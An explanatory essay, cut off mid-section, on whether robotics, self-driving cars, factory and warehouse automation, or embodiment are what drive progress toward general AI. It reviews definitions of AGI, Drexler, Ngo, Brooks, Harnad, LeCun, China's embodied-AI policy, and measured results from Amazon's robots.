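# Will robotics, driving or work with people drive progress toward general AI?

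## What would it mean for an application to drive progress toward general AI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), or general AI, is an AI system that can do most of what people can do across many kinds of task. Narrow AI does one kind of task, such as playing chess or sorting parcels. Researchers have proposed definitions and tests of general AI since the 1950s, and OpenAI has made it part of its stated mission. But much of the daily work in AI goes into particular applications, such as robot arms that weld car bodies, driverless cars that carry passengers, programs that write software, and humanoid robots, which have a roughly human shape.

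Forecasters and AI researchers disagree about which of these applications, if any, bring general AI closer. Some think no machine will be general until it can cope with the disorder of real homes and streets. Others expect the decisive progress to happen in software and AI research, with robots following later. Part of the disagreement is about what the terms mean. Published definitions of general AI differ on whether physical work counts, and people who say that an application "drives" progress may mean that it funds general AI, that it supplies methods for general AI, or that it requires general AI.

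### Does physical work count?

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This wording does not exclude physical work, such as that of electricians, nurses and warehouse pickers. How much robots matter under this definition depends on how one interprets "most" and on whether one counts jobs, hours or wages.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) measures AI against another standard, the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten abilities from a standard psychological theory, including reasoning, memory, mathematics and visual processing, and gives each a weight of 10%. On this scale OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and its successor GPT-5 scored 57%. The paper leaves out motor skills and touch in order to measure the mind and not the quality of its "actuators or sensors".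 The closest ability it includes is moving a pointer, such as a virtual mouse, quickly and accurately, so a system could reach 100% without ever handling a physical object. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) likewise starts from a taxonomy of human cognition.

The best-known grading scheme, from Google DeepMind, takes a middle position. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) rank systems by depth and breadth of performance. Their table, reproduced in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), uses "general" only for systems that handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that physical ability adds to a system's generality under this scheme but is not required for it.

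Other writers do make physical ability a prerequisite. *Physical AI* (2026) uses "physical AGI" for a system that combines broad understanding and reasoning with reliable action in the physical world, and that solves unfamiliar problems there about as well as capable humans. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's definition requires a robot body for some tasks, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is an emerging AGI according to Google Deepmind*. The 2023 blog post *When We Forecast AGI, Do We Mean In The Lab* discusses a still stricter definition, which requires human-level robots, bodies included, in mass quantities at under $25 an hour.

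A system that did every desk job better than the best people but could not load a dishwasher would be general AI under the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues. It would not be physical AGI, and whether it met OpenAI's definition would depend on how one counts work. The role of robotics also depends on whether physical work counts. If it does, every advance in robotics is part of general AI by definition, and the slowest physical skill to develop may determine when general AI arrives. If it does not, robotics can still matter, but only by contributing something to a system whose success does not depend on robots. Because the choice of definition can easily settle the argument, a forecast about robots and general AI means little until the forecaster says which definition they are using.

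### Demand, source and test

An application creates demand for general AI when a system that copes with many unforeseen situations earns developers more than one that repeats a fixed task. This pressure for generality is technical as well as commercial. In *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, Tan and Jaiswal (2023) write that robots able to do roughly anything humans can do are probably the most common application behind interest in AGI, but they give no survey or investment figures to support this.

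An application drives progress toward general AI when its methods or data improve AI on other work, which researchers call transfer. Predicting text is the obvious example. Companies trained models to continue passages of writing, and the same models could then translate, summarise, answer medical questions and write code, as the technologist Eric Drexler notes in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*. Large models like these, which developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks, are called foundation models. Robot builders now use a type called the vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes images and instructions and outputs robot movements.

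An application is a test of general AI if mastering it requires solving general intelligence as a whole. Computer scientists call such problems AI-complete, by analogy with "NP-complete" problems in the theory of computation. Mathematicians can prove that a problem is NP-complete, but calling a problem AI-complete has always been a judgement. Tan and Jaiswal propose the real world as the test. They believe most discerning researchers will stay unconvinced until an AI system has controlled a robot through live, uncontrolled interactions over an extended period. This is a claim about what would persuade researchers. Whether intelligence needs a body (embodiment) to connect its symbols with the things they refer to (grounding) is a separate dispute.

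Past judgements of this kind have often been wrong. Chess once looked like a test of general intelligence, but programs that can only play chess now beat every human player. Moravec's paradox is the observation that perception and movement are easy for people but hard for machines, while some reasoning that people find hard is easy for machines. So how hard a task is for people is a poor guide to how general a machine must be to do it.

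An application can provide demand, a source or a test without providing all three. Predicting the structure of proteins is of great value to biology, but *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) points out that DeepMind's AlphaFold succeeded at it with training and design specific to the task. The reward was large, but the need for generality was small. The opposite is true of the "coffee test" proposed by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine must walk into a random kitchen and make a cup of coffee. That seems to take a good deal of general competence, but the task itself is worth little money. Text prediction became a source although few customers would have paid much for the next word of a web page.

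Radiology is harder to classify. The work pays well, yet *When We Forecast AGI, Do We Mean In The Lab* quotes a claim that in 2023, eleven years after a breakthrough in image recognition, AI had barely touched the job market for radiologists. A practitioner in the same paper says that much of the job consists of talking with physicians, and that every hospital is different. Radiology therefore seems to combine demand for AI with a need for breadth. But the practitioner also blames regulation and locked-up data for the slow adoption, and these would hold back a general system too.

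### How engineers avoid generality

A task may require general intelligence in the form people do it, but much less once an engineer has changed it. For example, an engineer can simplify a robot's environment by fencing off the robot, fixing the lighting and delivering each part in the same position. Goldfeder and colleagues note that planning problems quickly become intractable in the worst case, but that an agent can avoid the worst case if it faces only a restricted set of environments, goals and actions. SAE International, a body that sets standards for vehicle engineers, also distinguishes restricted from unrestricted driving in its levels of automation. A Level 4 car drives with no human fallback, but only within stated conditions, so the operator can choose the streets and the weather, while a Level 5 car must drive wherever a person could.

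Another way is to build a specialised machine. A dishwasher cleans plates without hands, eyes or any concept of a plate. Engineers could build it without working out how a machine could wash up as a person does, with a sponge at a sink full of unfamiliar objects.

Engineers can also leave rare situations to a person. Much practical work has a long tail of these situations, which together cause most of the remaining failures. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, gives the example of a child running after a ball, which is rare on roads but common on playgrounds, so a system with only road experience may fail to model it. Self-driving cars show that going from 99% of a job to 100% can take many years, as *When We Forecast AGI, Do We Mean In The Lab* observes, though for many jobs a 99% solution is already useful if it fails gracefully. A person can often handle the rest by teleoperation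 (controlling a robot from a distance), which developers also use to record training data.

Handing exceptions to people reduces the demand for generality. If a machine handles 99 of every 100 items and a worker handles the other one at the same speed as before, the owner saves 99% of the labour, and a perfectly general machine would save only the remaining 1%. Generality is worth more where an exception cannot wait for a person, as at motorway speed, or where one failure costs more than all the labour. It is also worth more where fences, special machines and standby workers are themselves expensive. The demand for generality in a domain is whatever remains after engineers have used these alternatives wherever they are profitable.

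### Do demanding tasks produce general systems?

AI researcher Richard Ngo explained in a 2022 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP (*First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*) that a system can do well in a narrow domain by memorising heuristics. He said that long stretches of time, a wide range of environments or a shortage of data call for something that can "get more out of less". One might conclude that a sufficiently varied job will produce general intelligence in any system that learns to do it.

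Ngo had already given reasons for doubt in *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development*, an essay written when OpenAI's language model GPT-3 was new. Training changes a model's parameters in small steps that reduce its loss, a number that measures its error on the task. Ngo separates two questions: how much lower the loss is for general systems than for narrow ones, and whether those small steps lead to general systems or stop at narrow ones that do the task well enough. The "easy paths" hypothesis is that many environments lead training to general intelligence, while the "hard paths" hypothesis is that such environments are rare. The distinction matters for any claim about robots or cars because training on driving might never produce a general system, even if such a system would be the best possible driver.

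Ngo's main evidence for hard paths is historical. Work on chess, Go and the strategy game StarCraft produced systems that were each good at one game. He adds that training rewards performance on the tasks at hand, and that nobody has a principled way to reward success on very different tasks the system has not seen. Human evolution is weaker counter-evidence than it seems, because only beings whose environment did produce general intelligence can ask the question. Ngo also imagines giving other species as many neurons as humans have, with no extra energy needed to run them, and letting their brains evolve for a hundred million years. He expects that most would never reach advanced mathematics, though he grants that this experiment does not fully escape the same selection effect. His list of features that may have helped humans includes dexterous fingers and sharp senses, which are relevant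 to robotics, as well as teaching, group coordination and the detection of broken norms, which involve dealing with people.

Commenters on the essay objected that environments had not limited the field's progress. They said that no one had failed at Go because they lacked a Go simulator, and that OpenAI had trained GPT-3 without using all its text even once. Ngo replied that the relevant comparison is with better environments, which might have taken the field further. He conceded that GPT-3's breadth counted against his view. He still thought that its success at language, arguably without reasoning, resembled the success of programs at board games, though he considered it much weaker evidence.

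That comparison is now at least partly out of date. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 zero out of ten for on-the-spot reasoning and GPT-5 seven. But by GPT-5, developers had added reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards, here for solving problems with checkable answers. The gain therefore does not settle whether text alone would have been enough, and it is compatible with Ngo's view that the choice of training task matters.

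*Trust me bro just one more RL scale*, a later essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, mostly dismisses the stronger claim that better reinforcement learning environments will push progress above its existing trend. The trend is in time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. By the essay's naive extrapolation, AI systems would reach month-long tasks in three years, provided the tasks are self-contained and easy to verify. This is compatible with the view that a supply of new environments helps sustain the trend.

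### Does the market pay for general systems?

Drexler doubts that demand for applications will drive progress toward general AI. In *Reframing Superintelligence* he argues that buyers value AI for the services it performs, such as driving a car, proving a theorem or caring for a patient, and that no single service requires every competence. Providers compete on quality, reliability and cost, and optimising a system for a bounded task removes whatever the task does not use. He finds it implausible that training one undifferentiated network on both witty conversation and skilful driving would be the best way to get either, though a single system might offer both.

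He still sees value in generality, because customers keep asking for new services, and meeting those requests requires a general ability to develop new competences. In his model, that ability belongs to AI research and development, while the products stay focused. If he is right, there is much more pressure to make AI development general than to make cars or factory robots general.

Foundation models changed part of this picture. Looking back after four years in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler wrote that he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but that a single general technology had turned out to provide many of them. He now wrote that "generality facilitates specialization". Developers still adapt the general model to particular tasks because this improves performance and reliability and lowers cost.

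Suppose a specialised system costs *s* to build from scratch, while a general model costs *F* to build once and *a* to adapt to each task. For *n* tasks, the general model is cheaper when *F* + *na* < *ns*, or *n* > *F*/(*s* − *a*). With *F* = 1,000, *s* = 30 and *a* = 5, it is cheaper from the forty-first task onward. None of the forty-one customers needs a general system or could pay for one alone, but together they create demand for it. A domain adds to that demand only to the extent that the general model saves it work. If a robot needs its own data for everything, so that adaptation costs nearly as much as building from scratch, its domain adds almost nothing.

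Goldfeder and colleagues still defend specialisation. They argue that tasks can interfere with one another by competing for a model's capacity, and that when resources are limited, a system that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry will probably do worse at each than a specialist. They allow, however, that learning several tasks together helps when the tasks share structure. They would replace AGI as the ideal with a system that learns new tasks quickly, which is close to what many people already mean by general intelligence. Their argument, like Drexler's, is strongest for finished products. A car or robot arm that does only one job may still use software derived from a general model, or may have helped fund one.

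## Does general intelligence need a body?

Drexler argues for specialised services, and Goldfeder and colleagues for specialist systems, based on what buyers want and what engineers can build cheaply. These arguments would matter little if a machine needed a body to become generally intelligent, because anyone who wanted general AI would then have to build robots, or at least simulate them, even if robots never made money.

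The strongest case that general intelligence needs a body combines three arguments. First, words mean nothing to a machine unless they are connected to the things they refer to, and only senses and movement can connect them. Second, a machine can learn by observation which events tend to follow others, but it must act to learn which events cause others. Third, human intelligence, the only known general intelligence, develops in a body and builds on hundreds of millions of years of animal evolution. If these arguments are right, a model trained on text lacks a foundation for general intelligence that more text will not supply.

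People who argue that general intelligence needs a body often conflate three claims: that a system needs a body to become intelligent, that it needs a body to show its intelligence, and that physical ability is part of what general intelligence means. Only the first claim makes robotics necessary for developing the other abilities of general AI. If a system needs a body only to show its intelligence, developers could build the system first and connect it to a robot for testing. If physical ability is part of the definition, general AI requires robotics, but whether work on robotics would help develop its other abilities remains an open question.

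The claims are easy to confuse. In *How the Body Shapes the Way We Think*, Pfeifer and Bongard (2007) argue that the body both constrains thought and makes it possible. Early in the book they write that "intelligence always requires a body", then put it "more precisely" by ascribing intelligence only to physical agents whose behaviour people can observe. This turns a claim about the world into a rule for using the word "intelligence". They also say that software agents have no bodies in this sense, and that many of the book's conclusions do not apply to such agents.

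### Do words need a body to have meaning?

Rodney Brooks, who built mobile robots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote the classic attack on AI without bodies. He argued against the belief that intelligence consists of operations on symbols, which a perception module supplies and a reasoning module can process without reference to their meaning. In a standard puzzle about a monkey and some bananas, a person did the perceiving and gave the program a description of the scene in terms of boxes, bananas and what was above what. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) objected that a program would need quite a different description to decide whether the bananas were rotten.

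Brooks instead proposed the "physical grounding hypothesis", that an intelligent system must ground its representations in the physical world through sensors and motors. He therefore lost interest in typed input and output. He wrote that "the world is its own best model" because it is always up to date and contains every detail, so a robot does better to look again than to consult an internal description.

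One of the MIT robots, Herbert, wandered around offices and collected empty soda cans from desks. Its modules did not send each other messages. One module lined Herbert up with a can, and the arm started to move when wheel sensors showed that the body had stopped. The hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers. Herbert worked on many kinds of cluttered desk. But collecting cans is a long way from general intelligence, and Brooks granted that his hypothesis was an empirical one.

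The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave the problem of meaning its usual form in his 1990 paper *The Symbol Grounding Problem*. He imagines someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese, where every entry leads to more unknown characters. A person who already speaks another language might eventually decipher it, as scholars have done with ancient languages, but someone with no first language would never get past the unknown characters. Harnad thought that a computer working purely on symbols was in much the same position as this second learner.

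He also sketched a solution. A system could learn to recognise horses and stripes through its senses, which would ground the words for them. Definitions could then ground new words in those already grounded. For example, someone who knows horses and stripes by sight, and who hears that a zebra is a horse with stripes, can recognise a zebra on first seeing one.

Both sides can use Harnad's zebra example. His scheme requires some words to be connected directly to the world, but the rest can be built from those. Making that connection doesn't obviously require limbs. He suggests a neural network that receives sensory images and uses feedback to adjust itself until it names them correctly. Engineers later trained image classifiers in much this way, using labeled photographs. So a system with a camera and a teacher might ground at least some of its words without moving.

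Large language models revived the argument. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that learns to predict the messages passing between two people. They argued that however well it predicted the messages, it would never understand them, and that neither would any system trained only on the form of language. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as still "deeply divided" over whether language models understand what they read and write. *Understanding AI* (2024) argues that large amounts of text somehow mirror the world, so a model that learns the statistics of words also learns something about the world, and already understands language in an elementary sense. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) also concludes that these models ground their meanings.

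In *Language Writ Large*, a dialogue with GPT-4, Harnad (2024) admits that ChatGPT's abilities are surprising and that nobody understands how it achieves them. He still denies that it understands, because it has no direct contact, through senses and movement, with what its words refer to. He calls verbal grounding parasitic on direct grounding of this kind.

If he is right, bodies were necessary, but the people who wrote the models' training text already had them, so it does not follow that developers must also build robots. Harnad could answer that the person who recognised the zebra had at least seen a horse, while a text-only model has seen nothing. This answer is weaker against the many current models that also learn from images, audio and video.

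*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) sets the word "understanding" aside to avoid verbal disputes. That seems wise when asking which route leads to general AI, because a machine that could do most of what people can do would be general AI even if philosophers still denied that it understood anything. To argue that general AI needs robots, one has to show that a model without a body fails at something because it has no body.

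### Does learning about causes require a body?

A falling barometer predicts rain, but pushing its needle down does not cause rain. A system that only observes barometers and weather may never learn this, while one that can push the needle learns it at once. Defenders of embodiment infer that a machine must physically act on the world to understand causes.

Zador, Escola and colleagues (2022), in *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, blamed language models' trouble with causal reasoning and physical common sense on their lack of grounding in real-world experience. They also described a self-driving car that does not recognize the danger of a crate falling off a truck unless it has been trained on examples, and that may treat an empty plastic bag as an obstacle it must avoid no matter what. The car example also counts against this explanation, because a self-driving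 car has a body with sensors and wheels and acts in the physical world, yet by their account it still lacks physical common sense.

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, accept that an agent learns causes by acting, but deny that it has to act physically. They define embodiment as spatial presence in the physical world, and grounding as a consistent, causal link between symbols and something outside the symbols. A program that changes a line of code, runs it and reads the error message can learn what caused the error, because it has acted on something outside itself and seen the result. Ma and Narayanan cite experiments in which language models improved once they could use tools and respond to the results.

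Ma and Narayanan take intelligence to consist of motivation, prediction, an understanding of causes and learning from experience, and they argue that a digital agent can have all four. They say prediction needs no grounding at all, since language models predict text well enough to pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. Motivation requires some way to rank situations as better or worse, which must come from outside the symbols, but people can provide it by rating a model's answers. Programs have also learned from experience in non-physical environments, becoming superhuman at chess and Go through trial and error.

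They then imagine a language model on a server that has to earn a certain amount of money in a fixed time. It sells code fixes and small programs, tracks which earn the most and shifts its effort toward those. A cooperative person transfers money and gets it past websites that block bots, but contributes no ideas. Even this agent needs a human for a few tasks, though it doesn't have to be human itself.

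They still expect AI to arise first from embodiment, because a rich and consistent simulated world is hard to build. They also concede that experience in a body may be the only practical way to acquire physical intuition, a feel for how things move and fall. But they argue that intelligence as such does not need physical intuition, since it consists in mastering whatever environment an agent has. This argument works for an agent that operates only on the internet, but not if the definition of general AI includes physical work, because the environment then includes kitchens and building sites.

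### What do models without bodies show?

The expectation that a body would come first already looks doubtful. Zador and colleagues wrote in 2022 that until recently no artificial system could come close to passing the Turing test. Ma and Narayanan cite a 2025 study in which language models passed it. GPT-5 could do much of the on-the-spot reasoning that Hendrycks and colleagues tested. Even Yann LeCun, perhaps the best-known critic of language models, grants that they do very well at programming and mathematics. Much of the progress of recent years has come from typed input and output, which did not interest Brooks.

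These results are strong evidence against the idea that a system needs a body to develop anything like general thought. They provide little evidence about whether it can learn physical skills without one. They also don't show that text alone is enough, because many models now use images and tools as well. A model that runs code and sees the result is interacting with an environment, even without a body.

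A more moderate position, described in *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026), remains tenable. It holds that embodied grounding provides cognitive structures that training on language cannot. Testing this would require finding a task that involves no physical work, depends on such a structure and defeats successive models. The paper finds good support for embodiment in cognitive science and developmental psychology, but calls it more contested than grounding or causal reasoning. Steven Zucker, a contributor to *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), sees "widespread agreement" that embodiment is a key and perhaps necessary component of general intelligence. He suggests that this agreement may stem partly from "frustration in the LLM [large language model] kingdom", and warns that work on embodiment will reach a limit without better theory.

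### How much does human development prove?

Brooks argued from the history of life that language and reason are "rather simple" once a creature can move about, sense its surroundings and survive. By his dates, single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, the first fish and vertebrates about 550 million years ago, humans in roughly their present form 2.5 million years ago and writing less than 5,000 years ago. He took this to show that those basic abilities took most of evolutionary time to develop. Zador and colleagues apply the same reasoning to engineering. They expect matching the perception and movement of animals to be most of the work of developing general AI, and the remaining step to human level to be considerably smaller.

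However, the time evolution took to produce an ability is a poor measure of its difficulty. By Brooks's dates, the step from single cells to photosynthetic plants took a billion years, but robot builders don't have to solve photosynthesis. Many animals have seen and moved well for far longer than humans have existed, yet only one lineage learned to write and calculate. If that step were simple, we might expect more species to have taken it.

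Brooks considered another reading of the same history, in which progress sped up once evolution had produced symbols, so AI researchers could start with symbols and skip the earlier stages. He rejected it because mobile robots that relied on symbols performed worse than his own. That was a reasonable judgment of the robots of 1990. But developers of language models started from human language, one of evolution's latest products, and got much further than his argument would suggest.

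Pfeifer and Bongard base a different argument on how bodies work. A glass is easy to pick up because soft fingertips mould to its shape. Someone wearing a thimble on every finger would have to place each finger carefully. Springy tendons in the ankle absorb the shock of landing, so the nervous system doesn't have to control every detail. Movement also produces information. As an animal walks, nearby objects move across its view faster than distant ones, which reveals how far away they are.

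These are excellent reasons to design a robot's body carefully, but weaker reasons to expect general intelligence to come out of robotics. In one way they suggest the opposite, because a robot needs less control when a soft hand does part of the work, just as it does when an engineer fences it off and fixes the lighting. Pfeifer and Bongard go further and say that even mathematical thinking seems to require a body, and that computational theories of intelligence are "doomed to failure". Perhaps human mathematics did grow out of bodily experience, but computer programs now do a good deal of mathematics without a body.

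### The embodied Turing test

Besides arguing from evolution, Zador and colleagues, 27 neuroscientists and AI researchers in all, propose an "embodied Turing test". An artificial animal passes if observers cannot distinguish its behaviour from that of the living species. An artificial beaver, for example, would have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel would have to jump through trees. The researchers reported in 2022 that no AI system was close to passing.

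They suggest working upwards through the species neuroscientists know best, from worms and flies to fish, rodents and primates, so that each stage builds on the one before. Researchers would compare the artificial animals' behaviour with large collections of recordings of real animals. The tests could also cover memory, social interaction and the ability to keep learning.

The artificial animal may be a robot or exist only in simulation. So even this proposal, which is about as favourable to embodiment as any in the literature, does not require physical robots. Under the plan, most of the robotics work would come later, when engineers would adapt successful virtual animals to the physical world.

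It is also uncertain what passing the test would prove. A system might build perfect dams by methods that work for nothing else, as chess programs play perfect endgames. Zador and colleagues think instead that once a system reproduces one species faithfully, adapting it to other species, "and even to humans", may be straightforward. Their sequence of species could test this claim, which is the one that matters for general AI. If each new animal took less work than the last because the system reused what it had learned, that would be good evidence that bodily skill is a foundation for the rest of intelligence. If every species needed its own specialized system, building dams would turn out to be like chess and Go, which once seemed to require general intelligence but didn't.

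### LeCun's case for world models

LeCun, one of the 27, shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning. He left Meta in late 2025 and founded AMI Labs to pursue what he thinks language models cannot reach. According to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026), the company has raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion. In the article, he complains that Silicon Valley has become "LLM-pilled" and has produced a "monoculture".

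LeCun's alternative is a world model, which predicts what will happen next given the present situation and a possible action. A system can use it to compare the likely results of several actions before choosing one. His preferred design, V-JEPA, learns from video and spatial data, according to Storyboard18's *Godfather of AI Yann LeCun tells tech industry everything it knows about* (2026). It builds an internal representation of the world, so it doesn't have to predict details such as the movement of every leaf. At the VivaTech conference in June 2026, Observer reported, LeCun said that this could lead to systems that "can plan, can reason and perhaps all the way to human intelligence", but added that "it's not going to happen next year".

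He told Wired that language models are "becoming really good at generating code", but that "it's not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all" (quoted in The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*). Dina (2026) also reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he considers them a dead end. At VivaTech he was milder and said that better language models could be one path, though "kind of a slow way".

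In Seoul in October 2026, Yann LeCun said that predicting the next word works well for code and mathematics because their sequences are predictable, but that most of what happens in the real world is much harder to predict. He also said that no robot can do a task without being trained for it, and that nobody has built a fully self-driving (Level 5) car, even though a teenager learns to drive in a few hours. The Korea Herald reported his remarks, and the Chinese news site 凤凰网 relayed them in *“AI教父”杨立昆：下代AI须理解现实世界* (2026).

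LeCun's point is that the teenager can learn to drive in those few hours because people first learn a general model of the world, in this case over some sixteen years of seeing and moving. But his examples of failure are all physical. They show that language models have not produced physical AGI. Showing that they cannot reach general AI under a definition that excludes physical work would take a further argument. His remedy, a system that learns from video, does not depend on robots either. It needs cameras and a great deal of footage, and Ma and Narayanan place him among those who think a body in a simulation would be enough. If he is right, robotics will be an important use for world models, and perhaps a source of data, but not necessarily where general intelligence develops.

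### China's policy on embodied AI

In a recent post quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2026), Brooks wrote that the term "embodied AI" was "having its moment in the sun". Chinese officials took up embodied AI early. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), traces support from national and city governments back to at least 2023. It contrasts China with the United States and Europe, where many scientists and large companies regard language models as the most promising path to AGI.

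Much of the evidence Hannas and colleagues present is a timeline of official acts. In May 2023 the Beijing city government listed embodied intelligence among several new paths to explore in general AI. A national guide of October 2024 grades embodied systems in stages, the last of which is AGI. Beijing's plan for 2025 to 2027 calls for more than 100 key technologies, about 10,000 robots and an industrial cluster worth 100 billion yuan, or $13.8 billion. Premier Li Qiang included embodied intelligence in the government's annual work report for the first time in March 2025, and that October the Communist Party's Central Committee made it a target for accelerated development. Hannas and colleagues also list research centres and count papers by Chinese institutions. The number of papers rose from 2023 and spiked in the second quarter of 2025. Tsinghua University led with 43 papers in under four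 years, which is not a huge number.

The scientists they quote are often emphatic. Lu Cewu and Wang He say that large models' lack of physical interaction "has become a bottleneck on the path to AGI". Tan Tieniu calls embodied intelligence "the only way for the sustainable development of artificial intelligence". Others hedge, such as Huang Tiejun, who counts three paths to AGI (big data, embodied models and brain emulation), and Wu Zhaohui, who wants China to explore several at once. Wang Yequan and Sun Aixin combine two quite different claims, writing that embodied AI is either an essential pathway to AGI or "should even form part of AGI's definition itself".

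None of this is evidence that robots lead to AGI. Beijing could meet all its targets for robots and output without bringing general AI any closer, and robots would be worth supporting as an industry in any case. The quotations are only a sample and don't show how common these views are. "Embodied" in Chinese policy also covers virtual systems, such as a "social simulator" in Wuhan, as well as physical robots. Plans that do concern robots often rely on the technology that embodiment is supposed to surpass. In its 2023 guidance, the industry ministry asks for a humanoid "brain" based on large AI models, and the neuroscientist Pu Muming says that a language model can serve as the robot's brain.

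Hannas and colleagues list several advantages of embodied AI, including fewer hallucinations (plausible falsehoods) and better social intelligence, but they call these theoretical and report no measurements. They acknowledge that embodiment "per se will not lead automatically to AGI", and that it is hard to tell how much of the Chinese research will speed up AGI and how much will only make robots more useful. Government funding can still create demand for generality if robot makers find they need it to meet their targets. But the study describes no system that became better at law or mathematics because of what it had learned in a body, which is the kind of evidence researchers would need to show that robots lead to AGI.

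## Do factory and warehouse robots create pressure for general intelligence?

China's robot targets would create demand for general AI only if robot makers needed it to meet those targets. So far, manufacturers have sold millions of robots that need hardly any intelligence, because engineers arranged the work to require so little.

### How an industrial robot works

The standard industrial robot is an arm with about six motorised joints and a tool at the end, such as a welding gun or a gripper. To program it, a technician usually steers the arm through the job with a handheld control and stores the joint positions at each point, or plots the points in a simulation. The program also sets the speed between points and includes simple instructions, such as waiting until a clamp has closed. During production, a controller drives the joints through the stored points and corrects small errors many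 times a second. A good arm returns to the same spot to within a fraction of a millimetre.

The program contains no knowledge of cars or welding. It works because a fixture, a frame with clamps and locating pins, holds every panel in the same position. If a panel sits a centimetre too far left, a robot without a camera will weld a centimetre off the seam. Engineers designed the fixture and chose the path once, before production began. For a carmaker that welds the same body several hundred thousand times, that work adds very little to the cost of each one, and a robot that understood what a panel was would bring almost no benefit.

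Factories installed more than 600,000 new industrial robots in 2025, 11% more than the year before, according to the International Federation of Robotics, an industry association. China installed 354,000 of them, or 59%. The federation expects 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. Its *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, published in September 2026, puts the number in operation at 5 million, more than double the figure of seven years earlier. These totals do not separate robots that replay stored motions from those that use cameras or learned control, so they show how fast automation is growing but not how much demand there is for more intelligent robots.

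Amazon applied the same principle to warehouses. In 2012 it bought Kiva Systems, whose flat robots drive under a set of shelves, lift it and carry it to a worker. The robot lifts the same kind of frame whether the shelves hold books or shampoo, and the worker picks out the product. A later model, Hercules, navigates by reading a grid of markers on the floor. Amazon confines it to areas that only authorised specialists may enter.

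In 2025 Amazon announced its millionth robot, in a network of more than 300 sites. It also introduced DeepFleet, a model that directs robot traffic, which it expects to make the robots' travel 10% more efficient. Amazon built DeepFleet from records of how stock moves around its buildings. It calls DeepFleet a generative AI foundation model, but that label can be weak evidence that a model is general.

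Most of Amazon's million robots carry things. Only a few thousand are arms that pick up products or packages, according to an October 2026 interview with Scott Dresser, who runs the company's robotics division. The figure is relayed in *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. Amazon also still employs more than 1.5 million people, according to Infobae's *Amazon superó el millón de robots en sus depósitos* (2026).

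### The work that fixed automation leaves to people

Sales figures cover only robots that exist, so they don't measure how much buyers would pay for a robot that nobody can yet build. There is plenty of work for such a robot, since the global average is only 152 robots for every 10,000 employees, according to IFR.

Short production runs are the clearest case. A workshop that makes 200 brackets and then 50 hinges cannot spread the cost of a fixture over enough parts. Mixed parts cause similar trouble even on a busy line, since each kind needs its own grip and path. In bin picking, the parts lie jumbled in a container, so the robot has to find one it can reach and work out how to hold it. Cables bend as the gripper moves them, so a stored position soon becomes useless. Repair is harder still because the technician must first find the fault, which may differ between two machines of the same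 model.

Engineers have partial solutions to some of these problems. For example, a vibrating bowl can line up small screws so that a simple arm doesn't have to pick them from a pile. But these solutions tend to be specific to one part, and companies have to pay for new ones when the part changes. A robot that adapted by itself would save that money.

Warehouses have the same problem with products. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes putting new stock onto Amazon's fabric shelves, which workers do by hand more than 14 billion times a year. One warehouse may hold over a million different items, new ones arrive constantly, and Amazon knows their weights and dimensions only approximately. Hudson and colleagues measured workers on one floor stowing 243 items an hour. At that rate, 14 billion items would take roughly 58 million hours, or the full-time work of about 29,000 people,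 which creates a large incentive to build machines that can cope with variety.

### How well do adaptive robots work?

Amazon's arms now use machine learning to handle some of this variety. An early example is Robin, which uses suction cups to lift single packages from a pile on a conveyor belt. Engineers first tried rules, such as taking the largest or the highest package, and later trained a model on past picks to predict which grasp would succeed. 虎嗅网 reports that in a production test published in 2023, the best conventional method succeeded 92.28% of the time and the learned one 93.73%, over about 1.16 million picks each. *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (2023) reports that the fleet sorts several million packages a day, so removing almost a fifth of the failures is valuable. But the task only required learning about picking up packages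 with Robin.

The stowing robot that Hudson and colleagues built has a harder job, because it must fit items into crowded shelf bins with elastic bands across the front. Cameras and learned vision models estimate how much space the robot could make in each bin, and software matches the bins with waiting items. One machine pulls the bands aside. Another pushes the bin's contents to one side with a thin metal plank, then feeds the item in from a gripper with a small conveyor belt on each side. Engineers designed the plank movements in advance, and the robot chooses among them.

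The robots successfully stowed the item in 85.86% of 100,000 attempts. In another 9.31%, the robot failed to insert the item but kept hold of it, so the system could try again later. The remaining 4.83% were defects, mostly items that fell on the floor. The robots stowed 224 items an hour in March 2025, close to the workers' 243, but they depended on a person to take items out of their containers, check them and feed three robot cells. The success rate was 90.72% when an item fitted into free space or on top of another item, but 66.67% when the robot had to sweep other things aside.

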